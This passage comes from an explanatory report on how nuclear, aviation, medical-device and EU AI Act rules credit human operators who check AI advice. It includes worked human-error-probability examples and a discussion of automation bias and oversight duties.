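A plant owner can make some changes without NRC approval under 10 CFR 50.59. The owner first screens the change for adverse effects on functions described in the plant's safety report. If there are any, the owner evaluates the change against eight criteria, two of which are whether it causes "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident or the likelihood of an equipment malfunction. The owner can use engineering judgment to assess these increases, and so could add an advisory aid without calculating an HEP.

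In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed giving owners the option of using PRA results for these two criteria. The PRA would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC would have to have accepted that PRA in an earlier application. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth (several independent layers of protection). The July rule was apparently still a proposal in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC then finalised a different rule, on the use of government test data, as its first major change to reactor rules under the 2025 executive order behind both rules.

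Under the proposal, an HEP for advised work would have a direct regulatory use. In the earlier feed-and-bleed example, the operators had to act about once in 10,000 years, after both water supplies had failed. Suppose that core damage follows if they fail, that their unaided HEP is 0.05, and that they wrongly override 2% of correct advice. Assume also, as in the first event tree, that rejecting wrong advice always leads to success.

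| Advice error rate for this accident | *f* | HEP with the aid | Change in core damage events per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.027 | −2.35 |
| 5% | 0.65 | 0.052 | +0.15 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.085 | +3.5 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.335 | +28.5 |

Regulatory Guide 1.174 treats an increase of less than 1 per million years as very small and normally rules out increases above 10 per million years. With a 5% advice error rate, the increase from the aid stays below the lower limit for any *f* in this range. With a 50% rate, it exceeds that limit even at the smallest *f*. An owner who used the aid's average accuracy could therefore conclude that no approval was needed for an aid that performs badly in this accident. A PRA whose HEPs predate the aid would not cover the change either, because it has no event for wrong advice.

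*Report 3* in the 2026 online notes on AI in nuclear plants proposes stricter treatment. A passive AI display would need only the 50.59 screening and a check against the NRC's interface guidelines. Active advice in normal operation would also need a NUREG-0711 review and an HRA, and advice in emergencies would further need an analysis of independence and a plan to maintain operators' skills. Exempting passive displays from HRA is questionable because a display that leaves out an important alarm can cause omission errors without recommending anything.

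### What nuclear regulators say about AI

On a page updated in November 2026, the NRC describes its existing framework as "generally sufficient" for AI but says some areas may need more guidance. The NRC uses the term "super intelligence" on the page, which a September 2026 executive order directed agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" (NRC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026).

The assessment behind this conclusion covered more than 500 regulatory guides. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, an NRC presentation (Dennis, 2025), reports potential gaps in 71 of them. The gaps fall into eight categories, including manual actions that a guide assumes, and training and human factors engineering. The working group preferred new guidance to new rules. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether an application is complete.

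NRC staff have practised reviewing a mock application for machine learning that monitors the condition of equipment. Argonne National Laboratory wrote the application and Sandia National Laboratories supplied the evaluation framework, according to *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025). The team presented a draft report in March 2026, according to NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. For the same kind of system, NRC slides from May 2026 propose setting the level of scrutiny by four factors: the component's importance to risk, the purpose of the monitoring, the consequences if the monitoring fails, and how proven the technology is. The slides do not list people's ability to detect the monitor's errors as a separate factor, although it partly determines those consequences.

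The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published joint principles on AI with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian regulator in September 2024. According to NRC slides about the paper, the principles classify AI by its autonomy and the significance of its failure, and include human and organisational factors. MeriTalk describes them as potential requirements that industry "may adopt", so they do not bind applicants. Under its general safety principles, however, ONR expects an HRA of the human actions that safety depends on. This would include an operator's check of AI advice if the safety case relied on that check.

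The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued guidance on deploying AI in nuclear power in 2025. Stein summarises its contributions as human factors considerations, requirements for explainability and an approach graded by risk. However, participants in a trial of AI regulation organised by the OECD's nuclear agency concluded that explainability alone is insufficient for uses with higher safety consequences, according to ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*.

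None of these statements appears to specify how much credit an applicant should take for an operator who checks AI advice. An applicant can still propose a value, but has no agreed method for defending it, and a reviewer has no agreed basis for rejecting it.

### Aircraft and medical devices

Aviation regulators have long avoided HEPs for pilots. In its 1988 guidance on system safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration considered it infeasible to quantify the probability of crew error, and instead let designers take full credit for tasks that a crew could realistically be expected to perform correctly. In a risk model, full credit amounts to an HEP of zero, which is generous for an AI aid given how many pilots in the simulator obeyed a false fire warning.

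The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI into assistance to people (level 1), human-AI teaming (level 2) and advanced automation (level 3). Its 2024 concept paper sets objectives for the first two levels, such as giving users explanations they can act on and helping them share an understanding of the situation with the AI. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which also cover assistance and teaming. The human factors objectives are qualitative, and designers would show compliance through evaluations with users. Neither document sets a maximum rate at which pilots may follow wrong advice. Collision avoidance has numerical risk targets, but they apply to the whole system, with pilot response as an input.

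The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relies on tests. In its human factors guidance, it asks manufacturers to identify critical tasks, in which a user's error could cause serious harm, and to watch representative users perform them. It recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group. Manufacturers have to investigate the cause of each error, but the FDA sets no permitted error rate. It puts more weight on the severity of harm than on its probability, because the probability of use errors is hard to determine in advance. A test with so few people is better for finding design faults than for measuring *f*.

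Under a 2016 law, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, and so falls outside FDA regulation, if it meets certain conditions. One is that the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The law does not address how often they do.

For planned updates, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, changes within it need no new application. Such a plan could require a short test with users to catch the kind of harm that Bansal and colleagues found after an update.

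European medical device law similarly requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error, taking into account users' training and working environment. The usual standard requires a usability evaluation of the finished interface but does not set an acceptable error rate.

### The EU's duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to remain aware of a tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias. Awareness is a modest requirement, since the students in Skitka's study knew that their aid was unreliable and still followed most of its wrong directives.

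The Act sets no limit on how often overseers may miss an error. Article 15 requires providers to declare the AI's accuracy in the instructions for use, which gives buyers roughly an average advice error rate but no value for *f*. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two people to verify a match separately. All of them may still accept the same false match if the error is hard to recognise.

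Bye asks when an organisation has met its duty of human oversight, and whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". The article gives no measurable answer. A hospital could appoint a trained radiologist with authority to overrule the AI, and nobody would know whether the radiologist catches 30% or 80% of the AI's errors.

The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so providers need to check the amended Act for the date that applies to them. The duties mostly don't apply directly to aviation, because the Act leaves it to EU aviation rules to take its requirements into account.

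### Should a number be mandatory?

The case for numbers is that people can compare and audit them. The NRC argues that PRA results would make decisions about plant changes more consistent and predictable, and that a PRA can reveal weaknesses that other analyses miss. Bye thinks that analysts still have to use PRA to answer "how safe is it?" when a plant uses AI, and that safety requirements should be the same whatever the technology. An AI that is right 94% of the time fails far more often than the rate of about one in a million that Bye gives for nuclear process control. Other protections can make up the difference, but analysts can only tell whether they do by calculating it.

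The argument against requiring numbers is that they would be falsely precise. The FDA and the 1988 aviation guidance both treat the probability of user error as too hard to determine. Their objection is stronger for AI advice, because an analyst can use existing HRA tables to defend anything from about 0.01 to 0.5 for the same wrong diagnosis. If a regulator demanded a single figure, applicants would have good reason to choose the lowest one they could defend. Regulators have said little about HEPs for AI-advised work, and none of these positions is specifically about them.

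Stein suggests measuring reviewers' behaviour, including how often they accept or change the AI's output and how many deliberately inserted errors they catch. Testing reviewers with inserted errors comes close to measuring *f*. Stein proposes using the test results as a warning sign of growing automation bias, and a regulator could also use them as evidence in a safety case.

A regulator could avoid both problems by assuming that operators follow all wrong advice unless the applicant shows otherwise. With a 5% advice error rate and 2% wrong overrides, this gives an HEP of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, which is worse than the unaided 0.05. To show that the aid does no harm, the applicant would have to show that *f*, the share of wrong advice that operators follow, is below 0.62. A test in which operators followed the AI in no more than 8 of 20 independent trials with wrong advice would show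 this at 95% confidence. The applicant would not need to claim a precise value for *f*, or measure it at all if they took no credit for the human check.
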